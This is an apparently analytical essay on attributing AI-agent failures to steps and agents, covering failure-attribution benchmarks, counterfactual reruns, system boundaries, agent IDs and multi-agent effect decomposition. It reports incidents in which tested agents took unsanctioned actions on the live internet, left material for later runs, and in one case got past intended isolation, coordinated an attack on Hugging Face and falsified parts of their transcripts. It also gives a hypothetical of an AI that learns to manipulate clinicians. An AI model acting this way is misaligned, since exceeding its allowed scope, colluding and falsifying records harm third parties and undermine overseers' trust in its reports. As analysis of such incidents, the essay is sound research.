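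Bonagiri and colleagues report repairing 555 (42.7%) of 1,299 failed runs in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing. They reran the later steps only for the programming tasks. For the other three kinds of task they had a model predict the outcome, so 354 of the 555 repairs rest on predictions. On the programming tasks they repaired 41% of failures. Self-Refine, an older method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, repaired 80%, though with larger changes, so fixing a run evidently doesn't require finding the step that made it fail.

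Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, reran their agent, which had got 141 of 346 questions about proteins wrong. Their system checks the claims in a failed run against scientific papers and the web, and replaces false claims with corrected ones. It then restores the agent's memory as it was just before the edit and lets the agent continue. If the answer is still wrong, the system tries correcting other claims until it runs out of attempts. It repaired 65 of the 141 runs, or 46%. It repaired 36% of the runs that failed because of a false factual claim, and 49% of those in which the agent had found the right evidence but failed to connect it to the answer.

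A rerun can also succeed by luck. If the agent had a 25% chance of answering correctly on any fresh attempt, three reruns, each with a useless edit, would produce at least one success 58% of the time. Measuring a correction's contribution therefore requires comparing reruns that include it with reruns from the same step that don't. Shah's redrawing provides this comparison.

### Reading the log without rerunning it

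Most research on finding the responsible step uses only logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most of this research uses. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that require tools such as a web browser. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is hand-crafted and supplied 58 runs of up to 130 steps.

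Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When a run has several decisive mistakes, they blame the earliest. Shah picks the latest step that still has an effect, so the two approaches can disagree even when everyone accepts the same facts. For the shop's wrong decision followed by a wrong check, the methods give these answers:

| Method | Step held responsible |
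| --- | --- |
| Who&When | The decision |
| Shah's latest-step rule | The check |
| Shah's Shapley values | Both, equally |
| CausalFlow | Both, if it finds a repair for each |

Three experts labelled the runs in Who&When by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the definition of a decisive error is counterfactual, but that neither the experts nor the models tested it by changing a step. "Accuracy" on this benchmark therefore means agreement with the experts about what would have happened.

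Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for naming the step, but with only 14.2% accuracy. Random guessing would have scored 11.6% on the same average, mainly because the runs from the algorithm-built systems are so short.

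Later methods do better. The table gives the share of runs in which each method picked the same step as the experts.

| Method | Hand-crafted system, up to 130 steps | Algorithm-built systems, up to 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o reading step by step, without the correct answer | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | 29.3% | 52.0% |
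| Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* | 34.5% | 47.6% |
| Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast* | 33.3% | 45.4% |

As of October 2026, the best reported figures are about one in three for the long runs and one in two for the short ones. The order of the top methods means little. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested theirs on half of the data, where a single long run changes the score by more than three percentage points. Wang and colleagues report 52.0% for their own method, but Liao and colleagues list it at 45.6% in a comparison where no method sees the correct answer to the task, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues got only 25.9% when they ran it with GPT-4o.

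Jin and colleagues scored much higher on another benchmark, Who&When Pro, reaching 91.4% after training their method on other runs from that benchmark. When they trained it on a separate collection of runs and tested it on the original Who&When, it scored less than half as much. Random guessing also does better on Pro, at 25.7%, than on the original. The 91.4% is therefore weak evidence that the method would find the right step in a new company's logs.

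One reason for the low scores is that the consequences of a mistake can look worse than the mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe an agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the following steps trying to recover and going wrong again. A model that scores each step separately tends to pick one of these later steps. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues counter this by passing part of each step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on. Liao and colleagues trace information backwards from the visible failure, narrow the log down to at most four steps, and ask a model whether a small repair to each would have prevented the failure.

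Logs also leave things out. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, criticise earlier benchmarks for recording what agents wrote but not the inputs and context they had, which developers use when debugging. Researchers also define the responsible step in different ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the origin of a failure, which is the earliest point at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. It distinguishes this from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. In the shop example, the failed lookup could be the origin, and the decision could be the step to correct.

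Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by causing the failures themselves. *AgenTracer* builds its training data partly by replaying failed runs and partly by inserting faults. Researchers know where they inserted a fault, but they still have to check that the run would have succeeded without it.

### Accepting a task one will not do

Anyone using these methods has to decide what happens after the changed step. Philosophers know the problem from an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, although he could. That would be the worst outcome, because if he declined, someone else would review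 the book.

Suppose his review would be worth 10, another reviewer's would be worth 6, and no review would be worth 0. If the analyst uses what he would actually do after accepting, which is not write the review, accepting is worse than declining by 6. If the analyst assumes that he would write it, accepting is better by 4.

Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline. Their view is called actualism because it depends on what he would actually do. They also hold that he ought to accept and write, so on their view a person can have a duty to do two things together without a duty to do the first. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. They object that actualism lets him escape a duty by being lazy. Actualists can answer that if he accepts the invitation, the book gets no review.

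We can measure an effect without settling the question of duty. "Accepted" and "accepted and wrote the review" describe different alternatives, and each leads to a definite outcome. It would be a mistake to change only the acceptance, assume that the review gets written, and report the result as the effect of accepting.

The shop's agent could face the same situation. When the record failed to load, the agent could have promised the customer to check again in an hour. If it had then checked, it would have found the record, refused the refund and explained why, and the shop would have paid nothing. But suppose this agent never returns to a conversation it has left. The customer hears nothing and complains to the card company, which takes back the $400 and charges the shop a $20 fee. The refund therefore cost the shop $400 compared with promising and checking, but saved it $20 compared with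 promising and not checking, which is what this agent would have done.

Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of a decisive error makes the possibilist's assumption. It corrects one action, keeps the earlier steps, and adjusts the later actions so that they are correct too. On this definition, replacing the refund with a promise would repair the run, because the missing check would be added too. Liao and colleagues and Jin and colleagues instead let the run continue from the corrected step, so the agent would forget its promise and the run would still fail. Yet both groups score their methods against the labels from Zhang and colleagues' experts. *CoLFA* (2026) asks its model to judge how a correction would have affected the outcome "considering the subsequent execution", which could mean the later steps as they happened or as they would have happened after the correction.

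Rerunning the later steps seems better when the question is what one step did. The developer then learns that teaching the agent to promise a second look would make things worse unless something also makes the agent return. If the developer plans to change both steps, the analyst should replace both and rerun only what follows. Keeping the later steps unchanged makes sense only if they would have happened the same way regardless, for example because a separate program had already scheduled them.

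We have to guess what the professor would do after accepting, but the shop can often find out what a software agent would do by running test copies from the point of the promise and counting how often they return. If they return with probability p, a promise costs the shop an average of 420 × (1 − p) dollars on a false claim. This is less than the $400 refund when p exceeds about 5%.

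## Where the system ends and how its actions are counted

The shop's agent can keep a promise to check a claim again in an hour only if its scaffold has a timer, because a language model does nothing until other software gives it an input. If the scaffold has no timer, someone who counts only the model as the AI system will attribute the broken promise to its surroundings, while someone who counts the scaffold too will attribute it to the system.

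At least six things in the shop could count as the system or as part of it:

- the model
- the scaffold
- tools and credentials, such as the connection to the payment service and the password for using it
- stored memory, such as notes that the agent saves in one run and reads in another
- programs that the agent starts, such as the job it scheduled on a Friday to pay fifty customers
- parallel copies of the agent that are answering other customers

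The right system boundary depends on the purpose of the assessment. An engineer comparing two models would keep everything else the same and count only the model as the system. A regulator assessing a product would probably include everything the vendor sells as one package.

### What crosses the boundary

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the refund case, after the failed lookup, the arrows run from the model's working notes to the text of its tool call, then to the request that the scaffold sends, then to the payment, and then to the shop's loss. Once an analyst has decided which variables belong to the system, its actions are the values of the variables inside it that have an arrow to something outside. This rule is only an application of the definitions of system and action, not a published result, but it shows how the actions change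 when the system's boundary moves.

| What counts as the system | Internal events | Actions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The calculations behind each token | The notes, the tool call and the closing message, all as text | The request, the payment, the loss |
| Model and scaffold | The notes, the text of the tool call | The request to the payment service, the message to the customer | The payment, the loss |
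| Model, scaffold and payment service | The notes, the tool call, the request | The transfer to the customer's bank, the message to the customer | The loss |

When a model calls a tool to make a payment, the tool call is an action if the system is the model alone, but an internal event if the system also includes the scaffold. The payment is an effect unless the system includes the payment service, in which case it is an action.

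Moving the boundary can also change the number of actions. Suppose the payment service is slow to confirm the refund, so the scaffold sends the request again and the customer receives $800. If the system is only the model, it took one action, the tool call, which cost the shop $800 compared with a refusal that gave reasons. If the system includes the scaffold, it took two actions, and the second request cost $400 compared with waiting for the confirmation. The $800 figure is right for the model alone because the effect of its text includes whatever this shop's scaffold did with it, though the model's developer might object that the same text would have cost only $400 in a better scaffold.

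What counts as the action also depends on whether the system includes the agent's memory. Suppose the agent saves a note on Monday that customers with missing records should get refunds, and on Tuesday another run reads the note and pays a false claim. If the system is a single run, saving the note was an action, and Tuesday's refund may be one of its effects. If the system is the agent with its memory, saving the note was an internal event and the refund is the action.

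The agent performed one action if the scheduled job is outside the system, but there were a hundred, fifty emails and fifty payments, if the job is inside. Measures that cover only an agent's own moves can miss actions it delegates to other programs or agents. Using credentials to identify an agent's actions can include too many. If the shop attributes every request sent with the agent's password to the agent, it will also count refunds made by a thief who stole the password.

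*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a system from its instances, which may run in parallel. It defines a system as a model together with the software that runs it, such as ChatGPT with a particular version of GPT-4. An instance is roughly one chat session, defined by the user who started it and the history of the exchange. Asking for a new answer to the same question creates a new instance, because the two conversations can then develop separately. Combining two sessions also creates a new instance, because the originals can continue alongside it.

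Chan and colleagues treat instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as a bank account. They add that this may not hold perfectly, because two instances running on the same chip could slightly disturb each other's calculations. An analyst assessing one of the shop's conversations can usually assume the others would have gone the same way. But if the agent can refund only $2,000 a day in total, a refund in one conversation may prevent a refund in another, so the analyst has to look at both.

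### A test for finding the decisions

The rule about crossing values can be used to identify the actions once someone has drawn the boundary, but not to decide where to draw it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test that might help, based on the idea that agents would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

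Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips to the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. When an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the chances for left and right swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will start heading left.

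The test turns this into a procedure:

1. Give each variable a companion variable that stands for the rule behind it. Here, the rules are how the mouse chooses a direction, how slippery the ice is and how often the cheese is on the right.
2. Change one rule, hold all but one of the others fixed, and see whether the remaining rule changes in response.
3. Repeat this after cutting some of the links between the original variables, to find out why the rule responded.

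If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. It responds to changes in where the cheese is even though getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so the test labels the cheese as its goal. If its choice of direction no longer affects where it ends up, it stops responding to the cheese as well, so the test labels that choice as a decision.

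Suppose, in a similar experiment, that the shop changed its refund tool to charge customers instead of paying them, and said so in the tool's description. A capable language model would probably stop using the tool for customers who were owed money, while the payment service would carry out any request it received. On this test, the tool call is a decision and the payment is not.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on what the system includes. An installed thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained program usually would not adapt unless someone retrained it, so they count the training process as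 an agent but generally not the finished program. The process that made the system is therefore another candidate to add to the list.

The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision under the test and correct readings are the goal. If the analyst leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the analyst leaves out the readings, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues regard all three answers as reasonable. Similarly, an analyst who models the agent's notes may find the decision to refund there, while one who models only tool calls will find it in the call.

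Even with every variable included, more than one boundary may be acceptable. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each option will bring, and an actor picks the option the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues accept both a detailed model with two agents and a coarser model with one, but they reject a model in which only the critic is an agent. An analyst using the rejected model would conclude that the system is not trying to influence the reward it receives, although the actor and critic together clearly are.

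The test does not reliably separate agents that share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a person and a robot working toward the same outcome, it assigns all of the pair's decisions to a single agent. The researchers consider this an error and hope to correct it. The same problem would arise with several copies of one model working on the same task, which is when an investigator might most want to tell them apart.

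The proof that the test works assumes that agents always choose the best option and learn about every change the experimenter makes. The examples are worked out on paper, without experiments on trained systems. The test seems most useful for checking a boundary that someone has already proposed, because it starts from a list of variables and includes no procedure for compiling one.

Other researchers leave the choice to the user. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers defines an AI system as responsible for an outcome when it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the system believed that it could avoid responsibility by acting otherwise. On the first condition, he writes, "I simply take there to be a specific action variable", and he assumes that the system controls this variable whenever its program runs correctly.

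That is a reasonable simplification in a paper about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether the system controlled the duplicate refund. If the scaffold is part of the program and resends requests by design, the duplicate refund resulted from the program running correctly. If the resending was a fault, or if the program is only the model, the system did not control the duplicate refund. Someone has to choose between these descriptions before applying Beckers's definition.

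### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that some agents had gone beyond their task during a test of hacking skills. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

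Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The rest of the table follows by arithmetic.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with at least one | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Actions per run | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Share of runs with at least one | 21% | 3% | 0% |
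| Actions per affected run | 1.9 | 2.0 | – |

Mythos 5 took about seven times as many of these actions per run as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the share of its runs that included at least one was also about seven times as high. Within those runs, the two models took about the same number of actions per run. A reader who saw only the last row would think the models behaved alike. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in that row comes from one run.

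The number 19 depends on where one action stops and the next begins. AISI's incident report refers to the 19 as actions, cases and events. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which calls them "instances", and Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes the phrase "19 distinct instances of unsanctioned action". None of these words makes clear whether a message and a reminder sent an hour later, for example, count as one action or two. Splitting each of Mythos 5's actions in two would double its rate to 0.79 per run, but the share of its runs with at least one such action would still be 21%.

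That makes the share of runs a safer figure for comparing models, although one run may last much longer than another and so give the agent more opportunities. A rate per hour might better show how often such behaviour occurs, while a count of incidents would show how many times a security team had to respond. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page lists everything that happened as one incident. The same few days can therefore be counted as one incident, ten affected runs or nineteen actions.

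### Runs that use what earlier runs left

AISI says that the 19 cases formed a few connected behaviours and "were not separate incidents". They came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent using Mythos 5. One agent also left public messages and other material for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

Going by AISI's figures, even "one agent" may not mean one run here. Mythos 5 took 17 actions in nine runs, with at least one in each, so no single run can have had more than nine, which is fewer than half of the 19. If the single line of activity included most of the actions, it must have spanned several runs. AISI may instead mean that later actions grew out of what one run had started. Either way, an analyst can't treat the nine runs as nine separate pieces of evidence about the model.

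If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 would suggest a true rate between about 11% and 35%. The difference between the two models would also be unlikely to be due to chance. If both were equally prone to this behaviour, and chance alone decided which ten of their 78 runs were affected, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had at most one affected run only about 2% of the time. Neither calculation is valid if a run can change what a later run does.

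In an invented example, a tester does 40 runs, one after another, with a model that rarely misbehaves unprompted. When it does misbehave, it leaves behind material that every later run finds, and each of those runs has a 50% chance of joining in. The share of runs affected then depends heavily on when the first unprompted case occurs, even though the model's tendencies are the same. If the first case occurs in run 20, about ten of the remaining 20 runs will follow, so about 11 of the 40 runs, or 28%, will be affected. If it occurs in run 38, only about one more run will follow, and the total will be about 5%.

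At the extreme, one Mythos 5 run may have started the behaviour and the other eight followed. That would be one unprompted start in 43 runs (2%), compared with one in 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's report does not show that this happened, and some of the nine runs may well have started on their own. But the number of starts could be anywhere from one to nine, which is too wide a range for a precise comparison of the models.

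A developer would also want to know how often a model joins in when it finds material left by an earlier run, but that rate should include only runs that found some. To measure how often the model starts unprompted, a tester could erase everything each run leaves behind before starting the next, or count only the runs up to the first case. Neither was easy for AISI, because agents had left material on the public internet and some of them were running at the same time.

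Runs can also resemble each other because they share a cause. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. AISI thinks such tasks may push models towards breaking rules, although some agents did so even with correct instructions. To compare models fairly, one would therefore need to check whether the faulty instructions were equally common in each model's runs. The rates may also differ in ordinary use, since AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

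If an analyst defines the system as a single run, anything later runs did because of the material it left is an effect of that run. If the analyst defines the system as all 43 runs of Mythos 5, those actions are part of the system's own conduct. An analyst who includes the later actions in the earlier run's effects and also counts them separately counts them twice.

### Counting agents instead of actions

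*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation found over six days at OpenAI. About two weeks earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

They mainly counted agents, with one transcript for each agent's run. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those (about 58%) took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the participants were at most a few per cent of the total. The higher percentage is relevant to what agents do once they are in contact with others that are planning something, and the lower one to how often an agent in such a test ends up in an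 attack.

The counts for the two incidents are not comparable because AISI's 19 is a number of actions and METR's 700 is a number of agents. Counted by agent, AISI's figure would be 10, if each run counts as one agent. There is no total for actions in the Hugging Face attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 for each agent that communicated, but many of these were unrelated to the attack.

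The 700 agents did not decide independently either. METR examined a random sample of 30 agents' runs and found that 9 of the agents had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent, directly or through others. An analyst estimating that agent's contribution can't just divide the attack by 700, and also has to consider whether another agent would have taken over its role. An engineer counting the separate failures that led to the attack would probably find far fewer than 700.

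METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, which would be about 90 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, so it is unlikely to have changed the count of participating agents much. A count of individual commands would be less reliable, because it depends on every line being correct.

Some activity was missing from the data, and there was so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also reconstructed the times of messages, possibly with small errors. These errors hardly affect a total, but they could matter when working out which of two agents influenced the other.

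### What identifiers and logs can settle

Investigators could answer some of these questions more easily if agents carried identifiers. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance its own identifier, which they compare to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular plane and links it to its maintenance history. The identifier would have two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The system's part would change whenever the developer changed the underlying model, so an investigator could see which version had acted.

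An instance's ID could also link to any instances that created it or that it created. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates several others, possibly through different companies, and has them make fraudulent phone calls. If the phone company records the ID behind each call, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Without the links, someone who counted only the first agent's calls would find none, because the other agents made them.

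They suggest that a conversation should keep its ID when a user reopens it, and that each branch should get a new ID when a user asks for a different answer. These rules would make counts from different companies more comparable if all the companies followed them. A footnote mentions that an identifier could one day cover only what an instance did between two points in time, which would help with long runs, where "the agent did it" can be very vague.

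*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends agent IDs and explains why some existing records are not enough. For example, an internet address may not reliably identify a single agent. But extending the system to all software may be infeasible, because ordinary programs have no such IDs. The job that the shop's agent scheduled on Friday was an ordinary program, so its emails and payments might carry no agent's ID unless the shop had arranged for the job to pass one on.

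Users can also get around the links. Chan and colleagues point out that a user could copy the text of one conversation into a new one, which would then appear to have no ancestor. People who run models on their own computers might not attach IDs at all. Others could steal an ID or pretend that their agent was someone else's, and an innocent user might find it hard to prove that this had happened. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence in an investigation.

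*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving every log entry a unique identifier that is cryptographically tied to the model version and the agent's setup. It also calls for tamper-evident records, which reveal whether someone has altered an entry. These would make a log harder to rewrite afterwards, but they can't show that an entry was true when it was written. A company therefore also needs logs from software the agent cannot influence, such as the payment service's own record of each transfer.

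An analyst has to choose the boundary and unit even with a perfect log. In the duplicate refund, the log would show one tool call, two requests and two payments, all with the same agent's ID, but not whether the agent had done one thing or two. If the scaffold numbered each request and marked the second as a repeat, an analyst could count one action or two and explain the choice. An analyst can merge detailed entries later, but can't recover the separate steps from an entry that reads only "customer refunded".

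The most useful addition for counting runs would be a record of what each run had read from earlier ones. In AISI's test, this would show which of the ten affected runs had found material from another run before going out of bounds, and which had gone out of bounds without it. To learn what the runs that found the material would have done otherwise, AISI would have to repeat them from the same point with the material removed.

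## Effects that pass through people and other agents

In AISI's test, what one run left behind had further effects only because later runs found and used it. Similarly, a recommendation from an AI system changes nothing until someone acts on it, so its effect depends on how that person would have responded to a different recommendation.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI proposes a treatment based on the patient's condition. A clinician sees both the condition and the proposal, and either accepts the proposal or overrides it with another treatment. The paper uses "agent" for any decision-maker, including the clinician.

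### A proposal that the clinician would have rejected

Suppose the AI proposed treatment C, the clinician let it go ahead, and the patient died. An investigator wants to know what would have happened if the AI had proposed treatment E. The total counterfactual effect of that change is

P(survival if the AI proposes E, given what happened) − (1 if the patient actually survived, otherwise 0)

A positive number means that the change would have helped. In an invented example, the clinician would have accepted E with probability 40% and switched to a third treatment, D, with probability 60%. This patient would have had a 30% chance of surviving on E and an 80% chance on D. The total effect is therefore

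0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60

This makes E look like a much better treatment than C, but most of the 60 points come from D, which the AI would not have proposed in either case. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that a proposal can have a large total effect because it changes the clinician's response, not because it is better for the patient.

They define the agent-specific effect as the part of the total that travels through the responses of chosen agents. Here the chosen agent is the clinician, and the calculation compares three versions of the case:

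1. The AI proposes E, and the analyst records how the clinician responds.
2. The AI proposes C, the clinician accepts it and the patient dies, as really happened.
3. The AI proposes C, but the clinician does whatever they did in version 1.

The clinician-specific effect is the chance of survival in version 3 minus the chance in version 2. In version 3, the clinician lets the proposal go ahead 40% of the time, but the proposal is now C, so the patient dies. The other 60% of the time, the clinician orders D. The effect is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, which is 80% of the total.

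With several rounds of treatment, the AI also responds to the patient's condition, so in version 3 it repeats the later proposals it actually made, while the clinician takes the later actions from version 1. An older method, the path-specific effect, uses only two versions and blocks some arrows in the causal graph. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this method can fail, using the example of a clinician who ignores the proposals and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different first treatment could change whether the patient becomes critical, and so whether the clinician takes over. If the analyst blocks the arrow from the first treatment to the patient's next condition, the effect through the clinician is always zero, but if the arrow stays, the effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

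### What the AI recommended and what the patient received

"The AI recommended C" and "the patient received C" are both true in the example, but they describe different actions. The patient died, so the chance of survival in each row is also the effect of the change.

| Action | Alternative | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI recommended C | The AI recommends E | 60% |
| The patient received C | The patient receives E | 30% |
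| The clinician accepted C | The clinician orders D | 80% |

Giving a treatment and recommending it can even have effects with opposite signs. Suppose C saves 50% of patients, E saves 30% and D saves 80%. The clinician always accepts C, but accepts E only 40% of the time and otherwise orders D, regardless of which treatment would suit the patient. Giving patients E instead of C lowers survival by 20 points, but recommending E instead of C raises it from 50% to 60%. A developer who trained the AI to maximise survival would teach it to recommend the worst of the three treatments, because that recommendation often alarms the clinician into ordering D. If the clinician later came to trust the AI and accepted E 80% of the time, survival after that recommendation would fall to 40%.

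The description of the clinician's action matters too. In the sepsis model, accepting a proposal counts as doing nothing, and the AI's treatment then takes effect by itself. In a hospital where nothing happens until the clinician signs an order, "ordered E" might be a more natural description than "did not override". With that description, the patient in version 3 would receive E 40% of the time instead of C, and the clinician-specific effect would rise from 0.48 to 0.60. The whole effect would pass through the clinician, although every patient would receive the same treatment as before.

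### The simulated hospital

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their measure on a sepsis simulator that describes a patient by heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, glucose and whether they have diabetes. The eight treatments are the possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

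The clinician is also a program. The researchers trained it on the simulator's true probabilities, but trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities that made antibiotics look more effective, and vasopressors less effective, than they are in the simulator. A trust setting determines how often the clinician overrides the AI.

The researchers collected 100 failed treatments at each level of trust and found 9,197 single actions that, if changed, would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 points. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific effect was still positive at that point, even though the clinician no longer made any difference.

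The 40% applies only to actions with very large total effects in treatments that failed, so it doesn't show how often clinicians matter in general. A single trust setting also covers every patient condition, whereas a real clinician's trust in an AI would probably vary from case to case.

### Splitting the effect between agents and the environment

The clinician-specific effect in the first example leaves 12 of the 60 points unexplained. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, account for the remainder. Write Y₀ for the actual outcome and Y₂ for the expected outcome after the changed action. Y₁ is the expected outcome if the original action stays but all agents then behave as they would have after the changed one. Then

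Y₂ − Y₀ = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₂ − Y₁)

The first bracket is the part of the effect that passes through the agents' responses, and the second is the part that passes through the environment, here the patient's body. With the earlier numbers, Y₀ is 0, Y₁ is 0.48 and Y₂ is 0.60, so the clinician's response accounts for 0.48 and the treatment itself for 0.12.

An analyst could also change the treatment before the clinician's response. If the AI had proposed E and the clinician had accepted it, as they accepted C, the patient would have had a 30% chance of survival. The treatment would then account for 0.30 and the clinician's response for the other 0.30. The clinician's share is 50% in this order and 80% in the other. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who reports such a share should state which order they used.

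In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and put the patient on a ventilator, and the treatment eventually failed. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 0.374 of this 0.82 effect (45.6%) to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 (54.4%) to the change in the patient's condition.

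They divide the agents' part by Shapley value. They divide the environment's part among the patient's later conditions, according to how much knowing each condition would reduce the uncertainty about that part. In this case, knowing what the patient's condition would have been at step 13 would remove nearly all of the uncertainty.

The researchers suggest using such figures to assign blame. A clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI might not be expected to predict its responses. The researchers would then exclude the 26.5% of the effect that went through the AI's later proposals and assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame. This seems too precise, given how much the shares can depend on the order in which the effect is split.

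Across 600 failed treatments, they applied the method to 8,728 actions, again chosen for total effects of at least 80 points. When they measured the effects through the clinician and the AI separately, the sum could differ from the joint effect by as much as 95%. Shapley values avoid this problem. As trust rose, the clinician's share of the effect passing through the two agents fell to zero and the AI's share rose to 100%.

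### A carrier that disobeys its planner

In the second test, two carriers trained by reinforcement learning collect coloured objects on a grid and deliver them. A planner built from a Llama 2 language model gives them instructions. Delivering a pink object earns 180 points and a green one 150. A carrier loses points for crossing coloured cells, but far fewer if it holds an object of the same colour.

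In the original run, the planner told both carriers to fetch pink objects, and they scored 183.2 points in total. The researchers then made the second carrier disobey and pick up a green object. The planner responded by sending that carrier to the green delivery point, while the first carrier behaved as before. In the published example, the total rose to 199.0. The green delivery earned 30 points less, but the second carrier lost 45 fewer points on coloured cells, and the shorter trip saved 0.8 points.

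To find the agents' part, the researchers kept the new movements but penalized the second carrier as if it still held the pink object. Under the paper's penalties, the carrier would then have lost at least 120 points on its four green cells, compared with the 100 it originally lost on pink ones. The agents' part is therefore negative, and the environment's positive part more than offsets it. Percentage shares would be confusing in a case like this because one would exceed 100%.

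The Shapley calculation assigned all of the agents' part to the second carrier. The first carrier scored zero because it hadn't responded to the change. The planner had responded, but it also scored zero because its instructions cannot move anything on the grid. Any program that only gives instructions would score zero in this calculation, however much others relied on it, so a zero is poor evidence that an adviser made no difference.

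Changing the planner's instruction instead, so that it told the second carrier to fetch the green object, had the same total effect because the carrier obeys. But all of that effect now passed through the agents, specifically the second carrier, and none directly through the environment. So when the carrier is obedient, the instruction and the pickup have the same total effect, but it is divided differently between the agents and the environment. When the recipient can refuse, like the clinician in the example with C and E, the total effects also differ.

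### What the records cannot show about luck

Like the refund equations, all these calculations infer the random terms from the record of a past case. Their answers depend on assumptions about those terms that the record cannot confirm.

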